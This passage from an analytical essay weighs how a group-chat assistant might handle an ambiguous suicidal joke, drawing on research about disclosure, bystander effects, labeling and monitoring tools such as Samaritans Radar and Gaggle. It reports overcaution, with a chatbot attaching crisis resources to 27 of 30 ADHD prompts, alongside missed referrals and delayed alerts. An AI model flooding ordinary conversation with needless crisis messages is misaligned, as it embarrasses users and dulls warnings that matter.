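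*BEARING* (November 2026) reports a similar ceiling for deciding whether a speaker is addressing one person or everyone, based on several sets of recorded conversations. Its best models reached 55 to 56 percent, compared with 47.2 percent for always answering "group", and knowing which direction a voice came from barely helped. It concludes that the decision depends mainly on language. Written chats lack gaze and tone of voice, but people can tag each other by name, so the figures from speech may not carry over exactly.

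The decision is easier when an assistant only has to tell whether someone is talking to it. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) tested models on 40 artificial conversations between two people and an assistant, with lines written by a language model. When the wording made the addressee clear, two fairly small open models were right 98.6 and 99.5 percent of the time. When it didn't, and the models weren't told which way the speaker was facing, they scored between 55 and 70 percent, where guessing would give 50. A third model answered 61.9 percent of the remarks that were clearly meant for the other person. In Ben's group, that model would keep interrupting people who weren't talking to it, even before anyone mentioned suicide.

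These difficulties are mostly harmless for the afternoon message because Ben writes about himself, mentions the cause and addresses nobody in particular. Even if the assistant lost track of Ana's laugh, it would still know that the message was about the driving test.

### What group assistants do about distress

*GroupGPT* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses several models to decide when an assistant should speak in a group chat and to write what it says. After every new message, a small model reads the last 20 messages and chooses one of six actions: stay silent, offer emotional support, make a suggestion, correct a fact, add background knowledge, or adjust the style of the conversation, for example by calming an argument. A second small model removes personal details. If the first model chooses to speak, a larger model, GPT-4o, writes the reply.

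GroupGPT can therefore respond to distress, but none of the six actions is specifically for a possible crisis. "Emotional support" covers comfort, empathy and humor. Any of these might be fine for Ben's driving test, but the same category would also permit a joke if he disclosed suicidal thoughts.

Shen and colleagues tested how well models judge when to speak, using 500 excerpts from nearly 50 real group chats, some devoted to emotional support. After training on 2,000 similar excerpts, the best small model decided correctly whether to speak 83.4 percent of the time. Human evaluators scored 86.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.7 percent. GPT-4o, without that training, scored 58 percent, slightly below the 59.3 percent for random guessing.

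GPT-4o probably isn't that bad at judging a conversation. The researchers deliberately labeled the excerpts to favor speaking, so that the assistant would miss fewer opportunities, and they suggest that the larger models lost points by speaking less readily. A model that does well on this test has learned to speak often, which may suit a discussion of football but is a questionable starting point for deciding whether to interrupt a joke about death.

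The test also doesn't score excerpts that contain suicidal language separately. In a trial with 30 people, one of the six discussion topics was emotional and mental well-being, and 64 percent of users thought the assistant joined in at the right moments. Users were rating the whole experience, so their ratings can't show how the assistant handled anyone in serious distress. Another language model graded the replies for relevance, coherence, fluency and helpfulness, but not for safety.

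GroupGPT's short memory would be a problem in Ben's chat too. If the four friends send 200 messages a day, 20 messages cover less than two and a half hours on average, and the 50 that GPT-4o receives when it writes a reply cover about six hours. By 1:40 am the afternoon message would probably have dropped out of both sets. GroupGPT would then have to interpret "fr this time" without the earlier "kms" or the driving test.

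## What the rest of the chat cannot settle

Even if the assistant in Ben's group could match every reply to the right message and remember everyone's habits, it would probably still be unsure about the night message, "lol kms fr this time, anyway you guys are great". Some of the information it needs is outside the chat, where it has no access. The rest isn't in any message, because Ben is hiding what he meant or doesn't know himself.

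### What happens outside the chat

The four friends don't talk only in the group. Any of these invented facts would change how a reader took the night message.

| Where | A fact that would make it more worrying | A fact that would make it less worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages | On Tuesday Ben told Chi he didn't see the point of anything | At 1:38 am he sent Dev a clip of a comedian whose catchphrase is "for real this time" |
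| Voice calls | Ana heard him crying on a call at midnight | All four were on a call until 1:35 am, and he had just lost the last game |
| Life offline | His girlfriend left him that evening | Dev is staying over and can hear him singing in the kitchen |
| Before the assistant joined | He was in hospital after a suicide attempt two years ago | He has written "fr this time" after every lost game for years |

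These facts can matter more than anything in the wording. In the earlier calculation, Ana's starting estimate affected the result for the night message more than "fr this time" did, and one private conversation with Chi could justify a much higher starting estimate.

His friends have a milder version of the same problem. Chi knows about Tuesday and Ana knows about the call, but neither knows everything. An assistant that could read everyone's private messages and listen to their calls would know more than any of them, but it still wouldn't know what Ben thinks about when he is alone, and few people would want one.

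### What people deny

Asking Ben might not settle the question, because he might not tell the truth. The best-known figure on this comes from *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide* (Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs, 2003). The study used the hospital records of 76 patients who died by suicide, or in a few cases were left in a vegetative state by an attempt, while on the ward or just after discharge. The records showed what 50 of these patients had last told staff about suicidal thoughts, and 39 of the 50 (78 percent) had denied having any.

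Writers often quote the figure without saying whom it describes. Song and colleagues, for example, use it to argue that detectors must catch indirect signals, and they attribute the denials to 78 percent of "patients who died by suicide". The figure comes from 50 seriously ill people, not from suicides in general. Hospitals had admitted nearly two thirds of the full group of 76 because of suicidal thoughts or an attempt. Patients may also deny such thoughts for a reason Ben doesn't have, since an honest answer can mean a longer stay or closer supervision. Ben has other reasons, such as embarrassment or not wanting to frighten his friends.

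Treating a denial as a warning sign would also be a mistake. The 78 percent is a share of the patients who died, not of all the patients who denied suicidal thoughts. To interpret a denial, one would also need to know how often patients who survived denied such thoughts, and the study had no comparison group. If 90 percent of them did, a denial would be slightly reassuring, lowering the odds of suicide by about 13 percent. Busch and colleagues conclude only that a denial alone is not a reliable basis for judging risk. If Ben says "relax, I was kidding", his friends have some reason to worry less, but not enough to stop worrying.

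Figures from outside psychiatric hospitals are less certain. PsyBlog's *This Suicide Warning Sign Is A Myth* (2023) describes a meta-analysis of 70 studies, led by Catherine McHugh. It reports that 80 percent of people who died by suicide and weren't under psychiatric care had denied suicidal thoughts to a physician. But *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* cites a study in which only 8 percent of adults who died had denied such thoughts when their physician asked. The lower figure may be a share of everyone who died, including the many whom no doctor asked.

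Some people admit online what they have denied face to face. *Detecting Potentially Harmful and Protective Suicide-related Content on Twitter* (Metzler, Baginski and colleagues, 2021) looked at which tweets had caused peaks in suicidal content. In one, which about 900 people had shared, the writer said they had told a therapist they had no suicidal thoughts, although they had them very often. An outsider can't be certain that this tweet was serious either.

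### Intent that the writer doesn't know

Ben could also answer honestly and still leave the question open. Busch and colleagues found that patients' symptoms rose and fell a lot in the last week of their lives. In a single day, staff recorded one patient's suicidal thoughts, two denials, a fear of acting on impulse, and then a third denial. Some or all of those denials may have been true when the patient made them.

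Something similar but much milder could be true of Ben. At 4 pm he might have had no thought of dying, at 1:40 am he might have half meant what he typed, and at breakfast he might sincerely find the idea ridiculous. He might also have typed "fr this time" without deciding whether he meant it, in which case there was no settled intent for a better detector to find.

### How many people tell anyone

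Many people with suicidal thoughts never write anything for a detector to find. In *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues combined 94 studies with more than a million participants to estimate how many people tell someone. One of the researchers summarizes the results in Healthed's *Most people thinking about suicide don’t tell anyone*. Fewer than half of people with suicidal thoughts or behavior had told anyone, and the estimate was 38 percent for thoughts or behavior in the past month. In studies of people who had died by suicide, close to 60 percent had no record of telling anyone, although some may have told a friend who never reported it.

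Disclosure rates vary widely between groups of young people, so an assistant's makers can't assume that one rate holds everywhere. In *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample*, Brausch, Kalgren and Howd (2024) found that 75 of 100 adolescent inpatients had disclosed their suicidal thoughts. That rate is probably higher than among teenagers in general, because telling someone can lead to a hospital stay. *Transcultural differences in suicide attempts among children and adolescents* reports that 56 of 60 local patients in Vienna had talked about their suicidal thoughts before an attempt, compared with 18 of 52 in Istanbul.

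People who do disclose suicidal thoughts may leave out a plan or an attempt. *Initial Suicide‐Related Disclosure Characteristics, Motivations, and Outcomes Based on Sexual Orientation* covers 259 people who had disclosed something about being suicidal. About 22 percent had mentioned their thoughts but concealed a plan or an attempt, and another 5 percent had mentioned a plan but concealed an attempt. If Ben admitted the next day that he had been "feeling a bit low", that wouldn't show how far up the Columbia scale he was.

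It is less clear whether people are more open online. According to *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, Hallford and colleagues found higher disclosure rates in online writing than in speech, but the difference might reflect how the studies asked their questions. *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use* cites two studies of young people in which those who went online for help with suicidal feelings were less likely to tell anyone offline, so an online message might be the only sign.

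In 2014, Cheng, Kwok and colleagues surveyed 989 users of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, for *Suicide Communication on Social Media and Its Psychological Mechanisms* (2015). Of these, 119 (12 percent) said that in the past year they had told others on Weibo that they wanted to kill themselves. These users averaged 14.5 on a scale of suicidal ideation from 8 to 32, while the others averaged 11.1. This is good evidence against dismissing such posts as attention-seeking or hoaxes, which was how some Chinese newspapers had described them.

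The study didn't count how many people at risk had kept quiet, but its averages allow a rough estimate. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, about 60 of the people who had posted such messages and about 100 of the 870 who hadn't would score above 14.5. The real scores can't follow a bell curve exactly, because many people were near the bottom of the scale. Even so, Weibo users with high scores may well have been more likely to keep quiet there than to post such messages. The sample was also self-selected and had more educated men than Weibo as a whole.

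So a chat history of only jokes is weak evidence that Ben is well. It is also weak evidence that Ana, Chi and Dev are well, though nobody in the group is worried about them.

### Friends who take their cue from one another

Friends' reactions are useful partly because friends know things that aren't in the chat. But friends also take cues from each other. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, each member of a group is privately worried but concludes that there is nothing to worry about because the others seem calm, and the others may seem calm for the same reason.

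In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley demonstrated the effect by letting smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. Only 10 percent did when two other people in the room, working for the researchers, ignored it. In groups of three real participants, someone reported it in 38 percent of cases. If each participant had been as likely to act as a person alone, someone would have reported it in about 98 percent of groups. There were only eight of these groups, but the gap is very large.

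Suppose Ana is awake at 1:40 am, finds the night message odd, and adds a laughing emoji because she can't think what else to do. Dev sees her emoji and assumes she has talked to Ben. Chi wakes up to two friends who don't seem concerned. All three might be uneasy, yet the assistant would see only one laugh and no expression of worry. It would be wrong to conclude that all three had judged Ben to be joking. If the assistant then joked too, it would give them another reason to stay calm.

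Ana might also be laughing out of politeness. People laugh at friends' jokes to be kind, to fill a silence, or to avoid embarrassing the joker with a serious answer. Her afternoon "LMAO" may mean only that she has read Ben's message and is on his side.

In the invented chat, nobody answers the night message. His friends may be asleep or have muted the group. One of them might already be writing to him privately. Someone might have read the message, worried about it, and left it to the others.

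Darley and Latané tested that last possibility in another 1968 experiment. Students talking over an intercom heard one of the others apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before it ended, compared with 62 percent of those who thought there was one other listener and 31 percent of those who thought there were four. Students who thought others were listening probably felt less responsible because someone else could act. They weren't copying anyone's calm, since they couldn't see each other.

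These participants were strangers in a laboratory, and friends who care about Ben should do better. Even strangers often help. Richard Philpot and colleagues reported in 2019 that at least one bystander stepped in during about nine in ten of the public conflicts they studied in security camera footage. But Ben's message is easier to explain away than a street fight.

People close to someone at risk often have only indirect remarks to interpret. Busch and colleagues summarize an older study by Barraclough and others, in which 33 percent of people who died by suicide had made a direct threat in their last month. The figure rose to 55 percent when the researchers included less direct remarks, so about one person in five had only hinted. The participants in the Instagram project seemed slower than adults to see such talk as alarming, and other young people may be too.

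At 1:40 am, silence is likely whether or not Ben is joking, so the assistant should give it almost no weight in either direction. If the friends had chatted about lunch by noon without mentioning his message, their silence would deserve slightly more weight, but it could mean either that they weren't worried or that each was waiting for someone else to bring it up.

### Outside readers decide what counts as a joke

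This affects detectors too, because researchers or paid workers, rather than the message writers, usually decide who was serious. A detector's published accuracy therefore depends on guesses by people who had even less information than Ben's friends.

Metzler and colleagues published the manual that their coders used to sort 3,202 tweets containing words such as "suicide" and "suicidal". The manual lists three exaggerations for which "it is not clear if the writer is actually suicidal", among them "These people make me go suicidal." Elsewhere it gives "I forgot how suicidal math classes make me" as an example of plain exaggeration. The two sentences have much the same form, and either writer could have been serious.

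The manual's rule for such cases was that coders should label a tweet not serious if they couldn't tell whether it was. That was reasonable for a study meant to measure how much Twitter users saw of various kinds of content about suicide. Metzler and colleagues preferred missing a relevant tweet to counting an irrelevant one. But a developer who reused the labels to find people at risk would be training a detector to treat unclear messages as safe.

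The rule also affects the scores. The researchers' BERT model classified 32 percent of the tweets labeled "not serious" or "unclear" as stories of suicidal thoughts or attempts. Each of these classifications counts as an error, although some of the writers may have meant what they wrote.

Two coders then independently labeled another 750 tweets. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 for the six main categories but only 0.44 for separating tweets about actual suicide from jokes, metaphors and other off-topic uses. They nearly always agreed that a tweet was about suicide, but the second coder labeled only 44 percent of the first coder's off-topic tweets as off-topic.

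The sample probably makes human judgment look worse than it is. The researchers chose the 750 tweets from those their model had placed in the five relevant categories, so most of the obvious jokes were already gone. Kappa also tends to be low when one category is rare. Still, people building a detector most need reliable labels for jokes that a model has mistaken for something serious.

### A disclosure that reads like a joke

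The Instagram study has the same difficulty, although its researchers could read the surrounding conversation. In one of its listed errors, the model wrongly labeled a self-disclosure as hyperbole. The participant writes, in part, "next week I'll continue to be dead". A friend answers with exaggerated mock grief. The participant replies with delight, then says they had expected to get some work done until they remembered the internet.

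Most readers would probably take this for two friends joking about being exhausted or lazy. The researchers may have seen something elsewhere in the conversation that justified their label, or the participant may have disguised a disclosure as a joke and the friend played along without noticing. If the label is right, the friend's reply shows how misleading a friend's laughter can be, but if it is wrong, the model was marked down for a correct answer.

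Qadir and colleagues chose this exchange to illustrate their model's most common type of error. One example can't show how many of those errors come from doubtful labels, and there is no other way to check. The published agreement score for the labels, a kappa of 0.76, covers only whether a conversation was relevant to suicide or self-harm. Nobody calculated agreement on whether the talk was self-disclosure, about someone else, or hyperbole, because the researchers developed those categories as they read.

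### What accuracy against such labels measures

Qadir and colleagues' detector agreed with the labels 91 percent of the time on whole exchanges, so it is good at predicting how those researchers would judge them. This is useful because an assistant should recognize a message that would alarm all careful readers, and agreement with their labels is a fair test of whether it can.

How often the detector matches the labels can differ from how often it is right about the writer, because labels can be wrong. Suppose it chooses only between "serious" and "not serious" and matches the labels 91 percent of the time, and the labels match what the writers meant 90 percent of the time. The detector is right about the writers 99 percent of the time if its disagreements all fall on wrong labels, and 81 percent of the time if they all fall on correct labels. If its disagreements are unrelated to whether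 a label is correct, it is right about 83 percent of the time. The 90 percent is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure for private chats.

Mistakes the detector shares with annotators are worse, because they count as successes. If an annotator who has never met Chi wrongly labels "grey week incoming lol" harmless and the detector does the same, the detector's score goes up. A larger test set with the same kind of labels wouldn't reveal the problem.

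Labels based on what happened later can be wrong in other ways. Busch and colleagues warn that after someone dies by suicide, people may reinterpret a joke about death as suicidal ideation. If the person had lived, people would still take it as a joke. Most people with suicidal thoughts don't die by suicide. PsyBlog reports that 1.7 percent did in McHugh's meta-analysis. If researchers counted only deaths as real cases, they would label nearly all disclosures as false alarms.

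Asking the writers would be better. Qadir and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on labels from people with inside knowledge tended to outperform those trained on outsiders' labels. A researcher could privately ask people the Columbia questions soon after they write something ambiguous. That would probably correct many wrong guesses about "kms", but some people would still say they had been joking when they hadn't.

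## What a public false positive costs, and what a missed disclosure costs

An assistant that can't be sure what Ben means will sometimes post a crisis message when he is only annoyed about his driving test, and sometimes stay silent when he is suicidal. A public false positive can do lasting damage, and most misses don't lead to a death that a message from an assistant would have prevented. Treating the first error as a nuisance and the second as a death therefore exaggerates the difference in harm. Bentley and colleagues' chatbot test leans this way by rating a false alarm as having low potential for harm.

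### A crisis message about a driving test

Suppose that a minute after Ana's "LMAO", the assistant tells Ben he isn't alone and posts the number of a crisis line.

Ben now has to explain to three friends that he isn't suicidal. That is embarrassing, and he can't easily prove it, because someone who was suicidal might say the same. Ana may be embarrassed too, since the message implies that she laughed at a person in crisis. The message also ends the joke and the sympathy Ben was getting for failing his test.

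His friends might also start to see him differently. For Ben this would probably pass within a day, because everyone knows about the test. Chi has more to lose, because she jokes about her depression partly to show that she trusts her friends. If the assistant answers one of these jokes with a helpline number, it makes her look unstable in front of them. After a few such replies she may keep the jokes to herself, so her friends would hear less about how she is.

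These harms are plausible, but their size is a guess. A single mistake could do almost no harm if the friends just make fun of the assistant and go back to talking about the test. Other settings offer better evidence about what happens when software treats people's words as a sign of risk, starting with a Twitter tool from 2014.

### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline, launched Samaritans Radar, a free tool, on October 29, 2014. A Twitter user could sign up to monitor other people's accounts. When one of those people posted a tweet containing a phrase from the charity's list, Radar emailed the user the tweet and a link to advice on offering support. BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* gives "hate myself", "help me" and "tired of being alone" as examples. The charity wanted to give people a second chance to notice a friend's tweet that they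 had missed.

Samaritans didn't tell people that Radar was monitoring them or ask for their consent. Many of the strongest objections came from Twitter users with mental health problems, the people Radar was supposed to help. They worried that bullies could use the alerts to find out when a target was most vulnerable, and that people would start censoring their own tweets. Others mocked its false positives. Samaritans suspended Radar on November 7, after nine days, and later apologized, closed it permanently and deleted the data.

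HuffPost UK's *Why the Samaritans Were the Worst Possible People to Run Samaritans Radar* reported that the tool had scanned almost two million accounts and that more than 1,200 people had signed a petition against it. Some signers said that worries about surveillance had discouraged them from seeking support. This is evidence that such a tool can drive away people at risk, but weak evidence of how many, because petition signers oppose the tool more than most people do. The tool ran for nine days, which was too short to learn whether any alert had led a friend to help.

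Radar scanned only public tweets, so its users could have read every tweet it sent them. People still objected, because it added a judgment about the writer and delivered it to someone the writer hadn't chosen. Similarly, Ben's friends can already read "kms", but the assistant would add a public suggestion that he may be suicidal. If Dev added the assistant to the chat, the others may never have agreed to that.

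Ben's friends can easily avoid it by starting another chat without the assistant. That would also hide some disclosures from the assistant. Suppose the four friends would make ten real disclosures over several years, and the assistant would catch eight. If half of them move to the new chat, it would catch four. Its makers might not notice, because it would still catch 80 percent of the disclosures it receives.

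### School monitoring

American schools have used similar software on a much larger scale. Gaggle, one of the best-known products, scans what students write on school accounts and alerts school officials to signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. Fortune (2025) reported that about 1,500 school districts used it to monitor some six million students.

Companies rarely publish their false-alarm rates, but the Associated Press obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reported that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework.

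That precision is better than it may sound, because the software scans so much ordinary writing. But the figure covers every kind of alert, including nudity and violence, so precision for self-harm alerts could be higher or lower. It also doesn't measure how many students in trouble the software missed.

Some of the false alarms led to little more than an awkward conversation for students. The software flagged one Lawrence student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Officials called students in a photography class to the principal's office over suspected nudity in their pictures, and the students had to produce their own copies to clear themselves.

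Other students fared much worse. In a school chat, a 13-year-old Tennessee girl whose friends had been teasing her about her tan made a racist joke about killing people on Thursday. Gaggle flagged the joke, and the police arrested her the same morning. According to her mother, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. A court later gave her eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated the joke as a teachable moment. In a similar case, Snapchat's detection software flagged a teenager's joke about school shootings, and the police arrested her within hours.

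Both girls joked about violence against other people, and Tennessee requires schools to report threats of mass violence to the police. A school probably wouldn't handle "kms" the same way. The arrests show how much harm a misread joke can do when the alert goes to people with the power to punish, but only Ben's friends would see his assistant's post.

A self-harm alert can also lead to involuntary hospitalization. In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students, Gaggle sent nearly 500 alerts over four years, and 72 cases led to hospitalization under a state law that allows mental health examinations without consent. The hospital may have kept some of those students safe from real danger, but the published figures don't show how many were joking. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that a very high proportion of children who undergo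 these examinations remember them as traumatic.

Officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and they argue that this justifies the false alarms. If even a few of those students would otherwise have died, hundreds of pointless alerts could be worth it. But Lurye's article gives only the officials' word for the detections, and it doesn't show what would have happened to those students without the software. A group of current and former students sued the district over what they call unconstitutional surveillance.

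### What people do with a helpline message

A helpline number is the easiest thing for an assistant to post, and it seems harmless if the person turns out to be fine. Its value depends on whether people in trouble use it.

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Each described the most memorable occasion and what they did afterward. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one. One person, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", went to sleep without calling. Helpline messages left some people feeling dismissed.

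The same people did follow some of the chatbot's advice. About 22 percent tried a way of coping that it had suggested. Another 20 percent sought professional care, and 18 percent talked to a friend, relative or other peer. So the problem may be helplines, or how chatbots bring them up, more than advice from software in general.

This sample was unlikely to include many people who would call a helpline. More than half had never tried one. A third had gone to a chatbot because they feared that people would judge them, and about a quarter because they didn't want to be a burden, so a phone call to a stranger was unlikely to appeal to them. Only four said they had turned to the chatbot because of active suicidal thoughts. Respondents also volunteered for the survey through a mental health organization and wrote from memory. But Ajmani and colleagues cite earlier research on search engines that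 also suggests showing people a helpline number does little to make them use it.

All 53 were alone with the chatbot when this happened. In a group, the same message might make Ben feel both dismissed and embarrassed. If he had hoped Ana would ask what was wrong, a standard paragraph from the assistant would be a poor substitute, and Ana might think the assistant had dealt with the problem.

People may also stop reading such messages if they see too many. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for users aged 13 to 17. That October, the American child-safety group Common Sense Media published an assessment, also titled *ChatGPT for Teens*, in which testers gave the chatbot 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The group's clinical advisers thought none of the prompts needed a crisis resource, but the chatbot provided one for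 27. Common Sense Media warned that teenagers who see many needless referrals may have stopped reading them by the time one matters, though it didn't test this. It also counted a suggestion to see a doctor as a resource, so some of the 27 replies may have been sensible advice.

Hospitals provide stronger evidence that people learn to disregard frequent warnings. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of on-screen drug-safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct. But clinicians who get used to dismissing alerts may also dismiss one that matters.

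Ben's friends could develop the same habit. We estimated earlier that there would be 73 false alarms and about two real disclosures a year, so they would see roughly 36 needless crisis messages for each disclosure, all worded much the same. When Ben meant it, Dev might recognize the wording and scroll past both the assistant's message and Ben's.

### Exposing someone who is at risk

A public reply can also do harm when the assistant is right. If Ben meant the night message, he may have worded it as a joke so he could take it back. If the assistant replies with a crisis message that all three friends can read, Ben loses that option. He may deny everything and be more guarded the next time.

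A school monitoring alert can reveal more about a student than the risk it flags. In 2025, a public school district in Vancouver, Washington, released records of alerts from the monitoring software Gaggle to journalists. Newsday reported that at least six students in those records had potentially been outed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender or about distress over their gender. An LGBTQ+ advocate said that a self-harm alert in Durham, North Carolina, led to a student being outed to their family.

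The saved records were another risk. Gaggle had kept screenshots of students' writing, some of it about suicide attempts, and anyone with the link could open them without a password, New West Record reported. The district accidentally sent the links to the journalists. An assistant that stores flagged messages from Ben's group would build up a similar file. These reports cover individual breaches, so they can't show how often alerts expose people or whether exposure makes them more likely to harm themselves.

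Exposure might also help Ben. If his friends are privately worried but reassured by one another's silence, a public reply would make it much harder for them to keep acting as if nobody had noticed. That would help Ben only if they responded well, and the assistant may not know them well enough to predict that.

### What a silent or joking reply might teach Ben

If Ben is suicidal at 1:40 am and the assistant does nothing, he loses whatever help it could have brought. He may also conclude that telling people is pointless, and not tell anyone again.

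Courtney Ahrens's 2006 study of rape survivors suggests how that can happen. She studied eight survivors who had told somebody soon after the assault and then stopped talking about it for a long time. When professionals had reacted badly, the survivors came to doubt that telling anyone else would help. Bad reactions from friends and family reinforced their self-blame. Ahrens chose people who had gone silent, so her study can't show how often bad reactions silence people, and people may respond differently after disclosing suicidal thoughts.

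Some evidence hints at the same thing among people who have been suicidal. In the Instagram messages that Ali and colleagues read, a 15-year-old wrote that during a period that included suicide attempts, it had been hard to open up because people, including some friends, sometimes yelled at them for it, though this is only one person's account. In *Perceptions of helpful and unhelpful responses to disclosure of suicidality*, Metts, Sears and colleagues surveyed 2,952 users of a mental health app who had suicidal thoughts, and 56 percent had told someone about them. The other 44 percent may have kept quiet for many reasons, so the figure doesn't show that bad reactions silenced them.

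Friends can also become less responsive when someone discloses repeatedly, even though repeating a disclosure doesn't make it false. For *What can I do as somebody who only knows her*, Brien, Cliffe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 British adults who had seen someone disclose suicidal thoughts on social media. One described a person who had done so about seven times, by which point those around them suspected a ploy and no longer acted at once. Another participant became angry with someone whose disclosures she thought weren't genuine.

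A dismissive reaction plausibly makes a later disclosure less likely, but the evidence is thin and concerns reactions from people. Ben didn't address his night message to the assistant, so its silence would probably hurt him less than Ana's would. That would be different if he had tagged the assistant, or if it had joined in with a joke. A joke would show him that the assistant had read the message and taken it lightly, and it could encourage his friends to do the same.

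### How often ChatGPT for Teens missed a crisis

Common Sense Media's tests give an idea of how often a widely used chatbot misses a crisis in one-on-one chats. Testers posed as teenagers and used more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after. These included 390 different prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 called for a crisis resource, and the testers checked what the chatbot offered in reply to those prompts.

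| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, the chatbot offered none of the three resources in 26 percent of the cases where the psychiatrists thought a referral was necessary. Tom Siegel, who heads the Common Sense institute that ran the tests, told Indiana Public Media (*ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk*) that the chatbot should get this right every time.

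The headline figure covers several conditions, including eating disorders, psychosis and substance use. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, the chatbot offered at least one resource 88 percent of the time both before and after the launch, so it offered none about one time in eight. It named a hotline less often after the launch, down from 88 to 77 percent.

Even when the chatbot missed in this test, it usually encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult. It missed on about 52 of the 201 prompts (26 percent) but failed to mention a trusted adult on only about 12, so at least 40 of the 52 misses still included that encouragement. For some teenagers that may be more useful than a phone number, though others have no adult they trust.

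In an exchange closer to Ben's situation, a tester described symptoms of psychosis, including hearing voices, then wrote "I was joking lol" and asked the chatbot to forget it. The chatbot said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, but it also recommended speaking to an adult. If an assistant in Ben's group responded to "relax, I was kidding" by forgetting what he had said, it would have nothing to compare his next message with.

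Common Sense Media also tested the alerts that OpenAI sends to parents. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no alert arrived. The wider tests, which ran for weeks, produced only four alerts. Two came from an account used before the launch, the first after three hours and the second after three days. The two after the launch arrived within an hour.

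OpenAI disputes the findings. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that most of the testing may have ended before parental controls were fully active (*ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026). OpenAI had told Common Sense Media that a parent's account must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive. It also said a technical issue might have delayed the alerts, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. OpenAI employees review each flagged conversation before alerting a parent, and aim to do so within an hour.

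The three-hour rule weakens the alert results considerably. Common Sense Media checked its test accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its conclusion, but it didn't say how many accounts were in each group. Only older accounts received alerts, which it took as evidence that alerts depend on a long history of worrying conversations. But those accounts had presumably been linked for longer too, so the rule could explain part of the difference.

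The rule can't explain the missing hotline referrals, because those would appear in the chatbot's own replies. OpenAI says its data show more hotline resources reaching users under 18 over the period, according to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*. That could be true even if the chatbot named hotlines less often in reply to these prompts, since real teenagers write about other things and the number using the chatbot changes. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests, so the fall in hotline referrals may have little to do with the new teen mode.

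Common Sense Media's assessment found that ChatGPT failed tests based on three requirements of a California law on chatbots and teenagers. Common Sense Media sponsored that law, so it has an interest in the result. But the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute that ran the tests, which gives the institute a reason to be lenient with ChatGPT.

An alert to parents can also expose a teenager. One of the testers' invented characters was a 14-year-old girl whose mother had died, so an alert would presumably have gone to her abusive father. The test counted a missing alert as a failure, but an alert could have been worse than no alert for a real girl in that position.

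Common Sense Media's testers wrote directly to the chatbot, not in group chats, and many of their disclosures were explicit. An assistant in a group would probably miss more, because it would face messages like Ben's. But each miss might matter less, because someone else in the group could notice, which can't happen in a private chat.

### What a miss costs at the margin

The harm of missing a real disclosure is the loss of the good a response would have done. If Ben is suicidal, the harm of the assistant's silence is less than the loss of his life, because a message might not have helped him, and he might have got help without it.

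Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60 percent chance someone will talk to Ben by the next evening if the assistant does nothing, and a 75 percent chance if it responds. Missing his disclosure then lowers his chance of having that conversation by 15 percentage points. The harm depends on how much the conversation would have helped. Because the worst outcome is death, even a small reduction in risk is worth a great deal, though far less than the full value of a life.

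Some evidence suggests that being checked on helps. Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom reported a trial in 2001 with 843 people who had refused further care after a hospital stay for depression or suicidal thoughts. About half received short, friendly letters several times a year for five years from someone who had met them in hospital. Over the first two years, fewer of them died by suicide than in the group that received no letters, but the difference then shrank. A single automatic message in a group chat lacks that personal, sustained contact and may have none of the benefit, though it might prompt Ana to write to Ben herself.

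Crisis lines also seem to help people who use them. In a 2007 study, Madelyn Gould and colleagues assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to American crisis lines and found that they were less suicidal at the end of the call than at the beginning. The study had no comparison group, so some callers might have felt better after an hour anyway, especially if they had called at their worst moment.

A helpline message helps in this way only if the person calls. Suppose 2 in 100 suicidal people would call because an assistant posted the number, and the call would help half of them. The message would then help 1 person in 100, and the other 99 would be no worse off without it. The real share of callers could be higher, but none of the people in Ajmani and colleagues' survey called.

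The calculation also depends on what Ben's friends would do anyway. Ali and colleagues found that young people who disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm on Instagram often received real support. Some friends listened without judging, begged the person to stop, or suggested talking to a parent or therapist, and some checked in unprompted on people who had struggled before. If Ben's friends are like that, the assistant has little to add once they have noticed.

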